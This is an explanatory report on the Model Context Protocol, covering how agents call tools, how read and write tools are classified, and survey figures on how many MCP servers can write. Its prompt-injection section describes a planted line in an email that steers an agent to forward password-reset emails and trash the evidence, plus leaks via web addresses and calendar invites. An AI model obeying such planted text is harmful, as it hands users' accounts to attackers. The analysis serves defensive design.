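# Read and Write Access in AI Agent Tools: What MCP Servers Let Agents Change, and What Follows

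## How an agent uses tools through the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a named function, with typed arguments, that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a file, mailbox, database or website. Some tools only return information. Others make changes that outlast the conversation, such as editing a file, sending an email or deleting a record. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024.

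A language model on its own produces only text. Each time it runs, it works from its context, the text an application gives it, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any documents the application has added. The software executive Granados (2026) points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that a model without tools can only suggest steps for the user to carry out, and that it fills the gaps with guesses because it never sees the results.

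The application adds a description of each tool to the model's context. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and arguments in a set format instead of an answer. The application runs the function, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply.

MCP standardises the link between the application and the tools. A developer can write a single program for a code host or a calendar, and any application that supports MCP can use it. Without a shared standard, each application would need a separate connector for each service. According to the overview of the MCP specification, some of the idea came from the Language Server Protocol, which did a similar job for code editors and programming languages.

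The standard has spread quickly. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though automated builds also download them, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of people involved. Revisions of the specification are named by date. The current one is 2026-07-28, and the maintainers aim to publish the next on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

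### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and forwards the model's tool calls. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, usually for one service. A client is a component of the host that handles the connection to one server. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when it connects to a server for the user's local files. For most purposes, one can think of the host as dealing with the servers directly.

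Each server has its own client to limit what it can see. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and gives each server only what it needs. The protocol is also designed to make servers very easy to build, so the host handles the harder work, including security policy, user consent and authorization decisions.

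A local MCP server, such as the official file-system server, runs on the user's own machine. The host launches it and exchanges messages with it through the standard input and output streams that operating systems give every program. A remote server, such as the Sentry server, runs on someone else's computers, often those of the company whose service it connects to, and the host reaches it over HTTP.

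Local and remote servers also get their credentials differently. The Model Context Protocol's base specification directs local servers to take credentials from their environment, which in practice often means an access token that the user has pasted into a settings file. For servers on HTTP, it defines an authorization framework in which the client presents a token with each request. A token has a scope, the set of operations it permits.

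### A mail server with five tools

Consider an invented example, an MCP server for a mailbox, which connects the host to an ordinary email provider and offers five tools. Here, "mail server" means this program, not the machine that delivers the email.

| Tool | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `search_messages` | `query` | Returns the id, sender and subject of each matching message |
| `read_message` | `message_id` | Returns the full text of one message |
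| `create_draft` | `to`, `subject`, `body` | Saves an unsent message in the drafts folder |
| `send_message` | `to`, `subject`, `body` | Sends an email from the user's address |
| `trash_message` | `message_id` | Moves a message to the trash folder |

The first two tools return information and should not change the mailbox. The other three change something, and `send_message` also reaches people who have no connection to the agent.

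### One call from start to finish

Suppose the user asks the agent to find the plumber's invoice and reply that payment will follow on Friday.

Before the model can act on this, the host's client sends a `tools/list` request to the mail server, which returns a list of tool definitions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a definition contains the tool's name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts and which of them it requires. It may also contain annotations, which are labels in which the server describes how the tool behaves. The list can change over time and can depend on the caller's authorization, so a user whose token covers only reading might receive only two of the five tools.

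The host combines the tool definitions from all its connected servers and makes them available to the model. The model now has the user's request and a description of `search_messages` in its context, and it writes a call to that tool with a suitable query, without being told to use it. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself based on the context and the user's request, although it also recommends that a person be able to refuse a call.

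The host takes the call, works out which server the tool belongs to and passes it to the client for that server, which sends this request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_messages",
    "arguments": { "query": "plumber invoice" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the message format, JSON-RPC, a simple convention for asking another program to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the response to the request. A real request also includes metadata with the protocol version and the client's capabilities, which the specification's examples omit for brevity.

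The server checks the arguments and carries out the request, using its own token to access the user's mailbox at the email provider. A remote server therefore handles two sets of credentials, one that the client presents to it and one that it presents to the provider. According to a summary of the specification by ForgeCode, a software vendor, a server that passes requests on to another company's service must obtain a separate token for that service and must not forward the client's.

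The model does not need to see any of these tokens. The provider carries out requests that come with a valid token, so if the token permits sending, it will accept an email the model sent because it misread the user's request, just as it would one the user asked for. The server's tools and the scope of its token limit what the agent can do to the mailbox. Within those limits, whether an action matches the user's wishes depends on the model and any checks the host applies.

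The search succeeds, and the server responds:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "1 match. id: msg_204, from: Hartley Plumbing, subject: Invoice for March"
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the text to the context and runs the model again. The text shows that the invoice is message `msg_204`, so the model calls `read_message` with that id. The host returns the full email in the same way, and the model then calls `send_message` with the plumber's address, a subject and a sentence about Friday. When that result arrives, the model tells the user that the reply has gone out. For this one request, the model ran four times and made three calls, one of which (`send_message`) changed something outside the conversation.

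The model had to copy the id from the first result into the second call because the server doesn't have to store anything between requests. Until the 2026-07-28 revision, a connection began with a handshake, and a remote server could keep a session open across several calls. The maintainers removed both. Each request now has to contain everything the server needs to process it, and any longer-lived object, such as a shopping basket or an open browser window, needs an identifier that the model includes in each call that uses it. These rules apply only to the protocol's own state, so the effects of a tool call, such as the email that `send_message` sent, remain after the request ends.

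Calls do not always finish in one step. If a tool fails, for instance because a date is in the wrong format, the server returns a result with `isError` set to true and an explanation. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. If the server needs input from the user before it can continue, it returns a result marked `input_required`, the host asks the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The current revision uses this process for elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server ask the user a question through the host.

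### Tools, resources and prompts

A server can offer tools, resources, and prompts. The documentation of the project's Python software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Servers*, separates them by who decides to use them. The model picks tools, the application chooses which resources to read, and a person invokes prompts.

A resource is read-only data with an address, such as a file, a calendar or the layout of a database. The client fetches it with a `resources/read` request, and the host application controls how it is used. The application might let the user choose resources from a list, or add some to the context automatically. A prompt is a reusable message template. The user starts it from a menu or with a slash command, and the server fills in the text. A mail server could offer the user's signature as a resource and "summarise this week's unread mail" as a prompt.

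Resources only read, but tools can read or write. For example, `search_messages` and `trash_message` are both tools. An agent that searches a mailbox on its own initiative has to choose each query based on the last result, so it needs something the model can call. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) allows hosts to let the model choose resources too, but the protocol does not require it, so a developer who wants the model to be able to search in every host will write a tool.

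The protocol also puts no limit on what a tool may do. According to the specification's overview, tools "represent arbitrary code execution". A server's developer can put any program behind a name. The host sees the name, the description, the arguments and the result, but the code runs elsewhere, and if the server is remote, it runs on a machine the user cannot inspect. The form of a call doesn't show its effect either. A request that searches a mailbox and a request that empties it both use the method `tools/call`, with a name and some arguments. Since the July 2026 revision, requests over HTTP also include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between host and server can route or block calls without opening the message, but someone still has to know what the named tool does.

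### Prompt injection

Servers are isolated from one another, but the host puts the tools and results of all its servers in the same model's context, so text that arrives through one server can affect what the model does with another. Often this is intended. The Model Context Protocol guide to server features describes a holiday planner in which a prompt from a travel server leads the model to check the forecast on a weather server and then, through a third server, to enter the trip in the user's calendar and email a confirmation.

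Prompt injection exploits the same property. An attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker instead of its user. Suppose the plumber's invoice came from an impostor and contained a line telling any AI assistant that processes the message to search the mailbox for password-reset emails, send their contents to a certain address and move the invoice to the trash. The email enters the context through `read_message` and appears as text alongside the user's request. Language models have no reliable way to separate instructions they should obey from material they should only read. A well-trained model will often ignore the planted line. If it does not, it calls `search_messages`, `read_message`, `send_message` and `trash_message` in turn, and the server carries out each call with a valid token. The attacker needs only the user's email address,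 not the user's password or access to the server.

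## What counts as reading and what counts as writing

A tool call has two inputs, the arguments the model wrote and the state of the system the tool reaches. It has two outputs, a result that goes back to the model and a new state. If *t* is the tool, *s* the state before the call, *a* the arguments, *r* the result and *s*′ the state afterwards, then

*t*(*s*, *a*) = (*r*, *s*′)

A tool is read-only if *s*′ = *s* for every state *s* and all the arguments it accepts. Any other tool is a write tool. For example, `trash_message` is a write tool because calls with the id of an existing message change the state, even though a call with an id that matches no message changes nothing.

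Read-only tools leave the state unchanged however many are called and in whatever order, so software can call them early or repeat them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for agents inside companies, lets an agent call its read tools before it knows whether it will need the answer. The result *r* still enters the model's context, though, and can change what the model does next. For example, the impostor's invoice reached the model through `read_message`, which need not change anything in the mailbox.

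Taken literally, the definition leaves hardly any read-only tools, because even an email search may add an entry to the provider's log. Web standards writers faced this problem long before agents. Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for web requests, calls a request method safe if it is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Most servers log each request, and Fielding still counts the request as safe, even though the log might fill up and crash the server. Clicking an advertisement is also safe, although it often costs the advertiser money. Fielding does not hold the client responsible for these effects because the client did not ask for them.

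IBM uses a stricter rule in its documentation on tool labels, under which a tool that reads configuration but may modify a cache is not read-only. Each convention depends on a choice of which part of the world counts as *s*. For a user who gives an agent access to a mailbox, a sensible *s* includes the user's data and money and whatever other people can see, but not caches or the provider's own logs.

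### Properties that "write" lumps together

Saving a draft and sending an email are both writes, and few users would treat them alike.

Some writes only add data. `create_draft` puts a new message in a folder and changes nothing else, while a tool that overwrites a file removes the old text. MCP has an optional label for this difference. The difference is easy to check mechanically, but it classes sending an email as harmless because the mailbox only gains a message. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, distinguish destructive writes "by consequence, not by mechanism" and count sending as destructive because the recipients have read the email. In this report too, a destructive action is a write that deletes, overwrites, sends, pays or runs commands in a way that is hard to undo.

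Whether a write counts as reversible depends on who must be able to undo it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) counts a write as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. A draft passes because the user can discard it, but deleting a file from the paper's simulated cloud drive fails because the drive has no restore function. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) is stricter and requires the software that runs the agent to be able to restore the object by itself from a recent snapshot. Emails, public posts and deletions from a remote store that the software does not control all fail. The two tests can give different results for `trash_message`, because the mailbox has a way to move a message back but the provider has to carry it out. The invented mail server also has no tool for restoring a message, so the user could undo the agent's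 mistake but the agent could not.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system for running agents, defines undo mathematically: each reversible operation must have a reverse that restores exactly the earlier state. To undo a file edit, the reverse checks that the file still contains the new bytes, then puts back the old ones. If the file has changed in the meantime, the undo fails. L3M puts some operations, such as a local commit in Git, the version-control system, in a class between reversible and irreversible, because the software can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the change. Undo can also expire, since L3M keeps the old bytes only until Git clears out unused data.

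An operation can also be idempotent, meaning that doing it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as doing it once. If a connection drops before the response arrives, the request may or may not have gone through. The client can safely retry an idempotent request, but retrying `send_message` may send a second email. Idempotence is independent of how much damage a write does. In the classification by Kovalenko and Redchych, cancelling an order is destructive and idempotent, while adding an item to a shopping cart is easy to correct and not idempotent.

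A write may affect only the user's own data or also reach other people. Owiredu-Ashley calls this scope, and treats privilege, such as giving someone lasting access to a shared file, as another property. Scope often depends on the arguments passed to the tool. A calendar event without guests stays in the user's calendar, while one with an outside guest also reaches that person.

In an experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated workplaces and services, a filter took `send_email` away from an agent running GPT-4o mini. The benchmark then recorded no successful attacks, but in one run the agent passed the information to the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark missed this because it looked only for an email. That run was 2% of those with the filter, so it shows that the route exists but is little evidence of how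 often agents take it.

Several schemes treat scope and reversibility as a single distinction. *Agent-First Tool API* has a "write" mode for changes within the caller's own scope and a "commit" mode for effects that are irreversible or go beyond that scope. *Cordon* (2026) separates local changes, which software can roll back, from effects visible outside, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for. Combining the two usually works, because an email can't be taken back once someone else has read it. It fits less well when an agent permanently deletes a private file, since the deletion is irreversible but not visible to anyone else.

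### Three schemes for sorting tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classifies 177,436 public MCP tools by purpose. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools directly modify something outside the agent. The classes follow a taxonomy in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) drew up after a workshop with about 140 experts.

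These classes group tools by purpose, so they do not match the formal definition exactly. The taxonomy lists memory under reasoning, although saving a memory changes stored state. It lists sandboxed code interpreters under action, even if the code only adds numbers. These mismatches are tolerable when counting tools, but they are risky in a rule about which calls may run unattended.

There were too many tools to sort by hand, so a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified them. Fourteen people then labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81% of them. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Roughly one label in five is therefore open to dispute, so the shares of each kind of tool are approximate.

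Kovalenko and Redchych sort by effect, with a separate flag for idempotence. They built a simulated office to train small models in and a simulated shop to test them on unfamiliar tools, and gave every tool one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| PURE | Computes from its arguments and touches no state | Turn "next Friday" into a date |
| READ | Looks at state without changing it | Find events, list emails |
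| WRITE | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event, add to cart |
| DESTRUCTIVE | Deletes data, reaches other people or moves money | Delete an event, send an email, place an order |

Each label implies a rule for the agent. Before a WRITE, the agent should read the state it is about to change. Before a DESTRUCTIVE call, it should propose the action and wait for the user to confirm. The labels are reliable because the people who built the tools also assigned them. Their office has 18 tools for contacts, calendar, mail and tasks. It does not include a shell, which would be much harder to label.

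The third scheme comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026). Shavit built a check that compares each tool call with a plan drawn from the user's request, and wanted to exempt calls that could do no harm. Before running the experiments, Shavit sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand, based on their descriptions, into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, `get_webpage`.

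The experiments support this classification. In replays of logged attacks on an older agent, exempting the 44 local reads removed many false alarms without letting additional attacks succeed at the harmful step. Exempting `get_webpage` as well let more attacks through. The replays cannot show how an attacker would adapt to the exemption, but they are better evidence for where to draw the line than a definition alone.

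Each scheme leaves out a distinction that another makes. Stein and Shavit put an unsent draft in the same class as a bank transfer. Kovalenko and Redchych distinguish the two but have no separate class for a read that sends data out.

### Hard cases

A web fetch can send data out as well as bring a page back, because the address the agent supplies goes to whoever runs the site. An injected instruction can have the agent append a password-reset code to the address, and the attacker can then read the code in the site's log. Fielding warns against putting sensitive data in addresses but still defines an ordinary page request as safe, because the client did not ask for the side effects. That reasoning fails for a hijacked agent, which makes the request in order to put the code in the log. A fetch is a write if *s* includes the site's log, as it does for anyone worried about leaks.

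The published schemes disagree on whether retrieving something from the internet counts as reading. NIST's taxonomy, and Stein following it, count internet search as perception. *Cordon* counts a network request as an externally visible effect. Eisenach and colleagues treat a fetch as irreversible and let it run without review only because the user has listed the sites it may contact.

A database tool that accepts any statement in SQL, the standard database language, is a write tool even if it is named `query`, because some arguments change the state. An agent could use it to list last month's orders or to delete them. For this reason, Eisenach and colleagues classify their SQL tool as irreversible.

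Some older web content-editing software made the same mistake by putting the action in the address, as in "page?do=delete", so that requesting the page deleted something. A program that followed every link on a site, for instance to build a search index, could then delete the site's contents. Fielding makes the site's owner responsible for blocking such actions. A newer proposal, IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), defines a web request that carries a query and that servers following the standard must treat as safe. Naming an MCP tool `query` doesn't guarantee this, although the developer can achieve the same result by connecting the tool to the database with a read-only account.

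Reading an email can change the mailbox. Under IMAP, a common protocol for fetching mail, the ordinary command for fetching a message's text also marks the message as read, as neil noted when reporting a bug in Mozilla's mail program. A variant containing the word PEEK fetches the text without marking the message. One programmer who wanted to use this variant found that the download tool curl always sent the ordinary command, and asked about it in curl-library's *Fetching emails via imap without setting the "\Seen" flag (BODY.PEEK)* (2019).

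Many people use the unread mark to keep track of what they still have to deal with. If an agent reads the plumber's invoice overnight and the message no longer stands out in the morning, the user may forget to pay it. The unread mark therefore belongs in *s*, and a `read_message` that clears it is a mild write tool, even though the change might count as incidental by HTTP's standard, like a log entry. A developer who wants a read-only tool can use PEEK.

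Creating a draft is the reverse case, a definite write with little effect. The draft goes in the user's own folder, where nobody else sees it and the user can delete it. A strict read-only setting still blocks this, along with `send_message`, so the agent can't prepare replies for its user to check. However, the draft outlasts the conversation, and the user may later send it without reading it closely.

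Shells and browsers are general-purpose tools, so their effects depend on how the agent uses them. Both are write tools under the definition, but readers can infer little from that label about what the tools can do. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) sorted the effects available to one coding agent into ten classes, from writing a file to contacting a person, and found that the agent's shell alone could reach five of them.

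Individual browser and shell calls are also harder to judge than SQL statements. Someone who sees a SQL statement can usually tell whether it deletes anything. A browser call may specify only a point on the screen to click, and the same click can open the next page of results or confirm a purchase, depending on what the page shows. A shell command may run a script whose contents the call does not include. In the notation above, the effect depends on *s* as well as *a*, so a host that inspects only the arguments lacks some of the information it needs.

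### The five mail tools, classified

These labels assume that `read_message` uses PEEK, that the mailbox belongs to one person and that the provider keeps trashed messages for a while.

| Tool | Kind | Removes anything? | Can someone undo it? | Safe to repeat? | Who else sees it? | Kovalenko and Redchych label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_messages` | Read | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | Nobody | READ |
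| `read_message` | Read | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | Nobody | READ |
| `create_draft` | Write | No | Yes, by deleting the draft | No, it makes a second draft | Nobody | WRITE |
| `send_message` | Write | No | No | No, it sends a second email | The recipient | DESTRUCTIVE |
| `trash_message` | Write | Yes, from the inbox | Yes, until the provider empties the trash | Yes | Nobody | WRITE |

The label for `trash_message` is debatable. Kovalenko and Redchych count deleting a calendar event as DESTRUCTIVE, and trashing a message is a step toward deleting it. But WRITE fits better as long as the user can still restore the message. Stein's scheme would class the first two tools as perception and the other three as action, and Shavit's would class them as local reads and writes.

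### Labels for tools, servers and sessions

A label can describe one tool, a whole server or everything an agent can reach in one session. Stein labels each tool as perception, reasoning or action, because one server may offer both reading and writing. Stein labels each server as narrow or general-purpose, because the tools on a server typically work on the same environment.

The levels can differ in either direction. The mail server can write, since three of its five tools do. But if the user connects it with a token that covers only reading, the email provider will refuse to send or trash anything, so the server is read-only in practice for that session.

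Suppose a host has only `search_messages` and `read_message` from the mail server, plus a web fetch tool from another server. Under HTTP's definition, every tool and both servers only read. An agent can still use them together to send the contents of a password-reset email to a stranger in a web address. Model Context Protocol similarly describes an email search tool as neither safe nor dangerous by itself, and calls risk "a property of the session, not of any single server".

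Counting the stranger's log as part of *s* fixes some of this. The fetch becomes a write tool, and a session can write if any of its tools can. But how much harm a fetch can do still depends on what else the agent has read, and no label on the fetch alone can account for that.

Some schemes therefore label the whole agent. NIST's second taxonomy classifies a system by whether it can only read, write within constraints or write freely, and by whether its environment is trusted. For example, a research agent on the open web only reads, in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent in a trusted repository writes freely. Willison (2025) describes a simpler proposal by Tim Kellogg, who colours a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action. The aim is to keep an agent from combining red and blue tools.

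A session's label can also go out of date while the agent works, because some hosts load tools only when the agent looks for them. The coding agent in *Reachability, Not Observation* started with 43 tools and could find 100 more by searching. Eisenach and colleagues deal with this by having a person decide at the outset what the agent may reach. Any tool the agent later writes for itself has to stay within those limits.

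## How many servers and tools can write

The Social Science Research Council's *Read, Write, Act* (2025), an article about a sample of 2,874 MCP servers, reports that most servers let agents both read and write. The best available figures put the share that can write at about 36% of tools, 58% of servers and 65% of downloads, so "most" is true of servers and downloads but not of tools. A server with twenty tools counts as able to write even if only one of them can, and an unweighted count of servers treats a widely installed server the same as one that nobody uses.

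### The claim about most servers

*MCP in Practice* (2025), a policy brief by Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, examines servers listed in PulseMCP, an online directory. The researchers looked up how many stars, which are similar to "likes" on social media, each server had on GitHub, the site where most developers publish their code. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the servers into 15 categories, then checked and corrected its labels for the 50 most-starred servers, which have about 70% of all the stars.

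In all but two categories, the servers with the most stars could both read and write. The exceptions were finance and the database and search category, where read-only access was common. Almost no servers were write-only.

The chart mostly reflects popular servers. Ten servers hold 45.7% of the stars and the top tenth hold 88.3%, so the other 2,600 or so barely affect it. A category with three famous servers that write and a hundred obscure ones that only read would still look read-write. In their summary of the brief, Rosenblat and colleagues are more cautious than the article and write that popular servers "frequently enable" both reading and writing.

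Even among the ten most popular servers, some mainly read and others can make changes. Repomix and Context7 gather material for coding agents to read, and Framelink gives them designs from Figma, a design program. The researchers describe MindsDB as mainly reading from databases. The servers for GitHub and the 3D modelling program Blender can change things, as can Activepieces, which automates other services, and the browser tools Browser Use and Playwright. The two exceptions are not both small, since database and search servers hold 23.1% of all the stars.

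Stars are also a weak measure of use. A developer may star a project to bookmark it and never install it, and the MCP server may be only a small part of the starred repository. *MCP in Practice* (2025), the technology publisher O'Reilly's reprint of the article, adds that the study relied on a single directory and left out repositories containing several servers, so it may have missed some popular ones.

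The model also assigned its labels from only each server's name and description, and a description such as "connects your agent to Slack" does not reveal whether the agent can post messages. *MCP-In-Practice*, the public dataset built by first author Sruly Rosenblat, defines "read and write" servers as those that retrieve data and also submit or modify it. Read literally, that includes a translation server, which receives and returns text but changes nothing. The dataset's description page lists 2,888 repositories instead of 2,874, and neither it nor the article supports the claim about "most" servers with an overall percentage that can write.

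### Counting tools

Stein labelled individual tools, so tools and servers can be counted separately. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, then added the servers listed on Smithery, a registry. Of the 73,338 candidates, 19,388 remained after Stein removed duplicates, entries that were not servers, and servers whose documentation did not clearly describe any tools.

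The list of 177,436 tools on these servers comes from the documentation, so it omits any tool that a developer never described. A model labelled each tool using its name, description and arguments, plus a summary of the server. Of Stein's three labels, "action" is the closest match to a write tool.

| Kind of tool | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
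| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Most published tools cannot write, and labelling errors are unlikely to change that. People disagreed with the model on 19% of the tools they checked. Even if the people were always right, action tools would reach half of all tools only if the model had missed an action tool in about three-quarters of those disagreements and had wrongly labelled hardly any other tools as action tools.

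Stein rates each server by its highest-impact tool, so a server with even one action tool counts as able to act. By that rule, 11,174 of the 19,388 servers (58%) can act. The share is 64% among the 17,529 servers that Stein breaks down by type of work, and also 64% among the 3,854 for which Stein has download figures.

The server figure is more sensitive to errors than the tool figure. Suppose the model wrongly labels 5% of read-only tools as action tools. A server with nine tools, all read-only, then has a 37% chance of getting at least one wrong label and being counted as able to write. Missing documentation can cause the opposite error, because one undescribed write tool can make a server look read-only. When people judged whole servers, they agreed with the model on 78%. If about 1,500 of the 11,174 servers were wrongly counted as able to write, and no others had been missed, the share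 would fall to half. Most servers in Stein's sample can therefore probably write, but the margin is narrow.

### What the download share measures

Stein matched servers to their monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the usual registries for JavaScript and Python packages. These registries count downloads of a whole server and don't record which tools agents call. Stein therefore assumes that each download amounts to one use of every tool on the server.

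The 64.8% is best read as the share of write tools among the tools that installs make available to agents. The mail server, for example, has five tools, three of which write. If 1,000 people install it, the method records 5,000 tool downloads, and 3,000 of them (60%) are for write tools. The result is the same if all 1,000 people only search their mail. A server with fifty tools also counts ten times as much as a server with five tools and the same number of installs.

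Download counts miss some installs and overcount others. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a fresh virtual machine adds a download each time, even for a server the agent never calls. Connectors switched on inside a chatbot, cached copies and remote servers add no downloads. Remote servers are a large omission, as *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that 49.7% of the servers in the official MCP registry were available only remotely in August 2026, up from 42.6% in July.

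Stein compared the downloads with usage counts from Smithery, which include remote servers. Software and IT servers made up 90% of the downloads but about 80% of the uses on Smithery, so the download figures overrepresent developers. The comparison covers only the type of work, not whether the tools write, so it cannot show how much the 64.8% would change using Smithery's counts.

### How all three shares can be true

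The share of servers that can write (58%) is higher than the share of tools that can (36%), partly because a server needs only one write tool to qualify. Given that, the server share is surprisingly low.

Stein's servers have about nine tools each on average. Suppose write tools were spread at random, so that every tool had a 36% chance of being one, whatever server it was on. A server with *n* tools would then have no write tool with probability 0.64ⁿ, and the chance of at least one would be

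1 − 0.64⁹ ≈ 0.98

About 98% of servers would be able to write if all of them had nine tools. The true figure is lower partly because servers vary in size, and a server with only one tool would have a 36% chance. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the registry's locally run npm packages, started those that would start, and found a median of 8 tools per server, a mean of 14.2 and a maximum of 300. If Stein's servers varied as much around their smaller average, random spreading would still give roughly 80% of them a write tool. (This estimate uses a log-normal distribution, which fits Afsar's figures well.)

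Stein found a share of 58% or 64%, depending on the base, so write tools must be concentrated on some servers and absent from others. Servers with any action tools have nearly six each on average, while thousands of others have only tools that look things up or analyse them.

Downloads add a second effect because a few servers receive most of them. The numbers below are invented, but the resulting shares are close to the real ones.

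| Type of server | Number of servers | Tools on each | Write tools on each | Downloads of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 4 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary, with write tools | 5 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Very popular, with write tools | 1 | 9 | 7 | 240 |

Six of the ten servers (60%) can write. The ordinary servers have 25 write tools and the popular one has 7, so 32 of the 90 tools (36%) can write. Stein's method counts downloads by multiplying each server's number of tools by its installs. By this method, write tools receive 5 × 5 × 10 + 7 × 240 = 1,930 of the 9 × 330 = 2,970 downloads, or 65%.

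The popular server has 73% of the installs in this example. Real downloads are about as concentrated on npm, where the top 13 servers in Stein's data account for 79.3% of downloads, compared with 42.9% for the top 13 on PyPI.

A few popular servers can therefore determine the download share. If the popular server in the example had two write tools instead of seven, the share of tools that can write would drop from 36% to 30%, but the share of downloads would drop from 65% to 25%. Although the sample has 42,498 tools, the 65% depends heavily on a handful of labels, and Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few heavily used servers could distort the results.

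### Growth and general-purpose tools

Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024, the month MCP came out, to 65% in February 2026. Among official servers, which registered companies publish for their own services or products, the share rose from 21% to 71%. These servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the data.

The size of the rise is uncertain because the early figures are based on few downloads, about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026. One or two popular servers could have changed the early shares a lot. Because most of the downloads came late, the average for all 16 months, 64.8%, is almost the same as the figure for the last month.

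The increase came at first from tools for particular programs and online services, and later mostly from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein labels these later, general-purpose tools a whole server at a time.

General-purpose tools are 14.3% of published tools but received 45.4% of downloads over the whole period. Their monthly share of downloads rose from 41% to 50%, while general-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers. The increase therefore came from a change in what people installed.

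Action tools, which can write, made up 94% of downloads of general-purpose tools, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in a limited setting, such as a single service's data. Much of the write access that people install is therefore general-purpose, which is the hardest kind to judge in advance.

The general-purpose label is less reliable than the action label. Six people who checked it agreed with the model on 72% of servers, and agreement beyond chance was only fair (Fleiss' kappa of 0.3, against 0.7 for the action label). Stein also fitted a curve to the trend. The curve levels off at 55% of downloads, but the 95% interval runs from 50% to 100%. The data show that general-purpose tools became more popular, but they are weak evidence of where the growth will end.

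### What servers' code can do

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code, rather than the documentation, of 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market for calls to functions that reach sensitive resources. It found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls (such as those that start other programs) in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and low-level memory calls in 25 (1%).

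*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar scan of 8,060 servers from six directories. The scan excluded more than half of the original listings because they were empty, abandoned or otherwise unusable. Of the servers scanned, 4,095 (51%) called at least one sensitive function, more than 2,700 made network requests, and about 1,410 (17%) ran system commands. The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, 11.2%, for servers whose code may call sensitive functions, which does not match the detailed results.

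The two scans report very different rates of system access, 48% and 17%. Li and colleagues define it more broadly, to include managing processes and changing settings, and they took their servers from one directory without the same filtering. Either difference could account for some of the gap. A figure for "servers with system access" is hard to interpret without a list of the functions it counts.

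Neither scan can show how many servers let an agent write, for three reasons. First, the same function can often both read and write. Python's `open()` can read a file or overwrite it, depending on its arguments, and Li and colleagues put reading and writing files in one category. Second, much writing happens on other systems, through network requests. The invented mail server makes network requests both to search messages and to send them, so a scan for network calls cannot distinguish reading from writing. Third, a server may use a function for its own purposes. A server that runs a system command to look up a project's history has system access, but the agent may have no way to choose the command.

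The scans are better evidence of what a server's program could do to the machine it runs on if its developer were malicious or an attacker found a bug. An agent limited to read-only tools might still be connected to such a server.

### Destructive tools and later samples

Some write tools can do no more than save a draft, so Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted the more dangerous ones, destructive tools. They call a tool destructive if at least one possible call to it is destructive, which is nearly the definition given earlier. They drew 40 repositories from a sample of 1,000 in the official MCP registry and had two language models read the code and list every tool. Of the 1,519 tools, 319 (21%) were destructive.

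That percentage describes the 40 repositories, not the whole registry. Ten of the 40 came from the 200 most-starred repositories, which the researchers sampled far more heavily than the others. The 40 repositories also averaged 38 tools each, well above Afsar's 14.2, so a few very large servers may strongly influence the percentage.

The models probably label slightly too many tools as destructive. Two people checked 60 tools from the wider study, and whenever they disagreed with the models about destructiveness, the models had called a tool destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as one that renames a project. Yao and colleagues estimate that correcting for this would remove about 12% of destructive tools. The same correction would lower the 21% figure for the 40 repositories to about 18%.

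The 21% is compatible with Stein's 36%, since not every write is destructive. But subtracting one figure from the other does not give the share of non-destructive writes, because the samples and methods differ.

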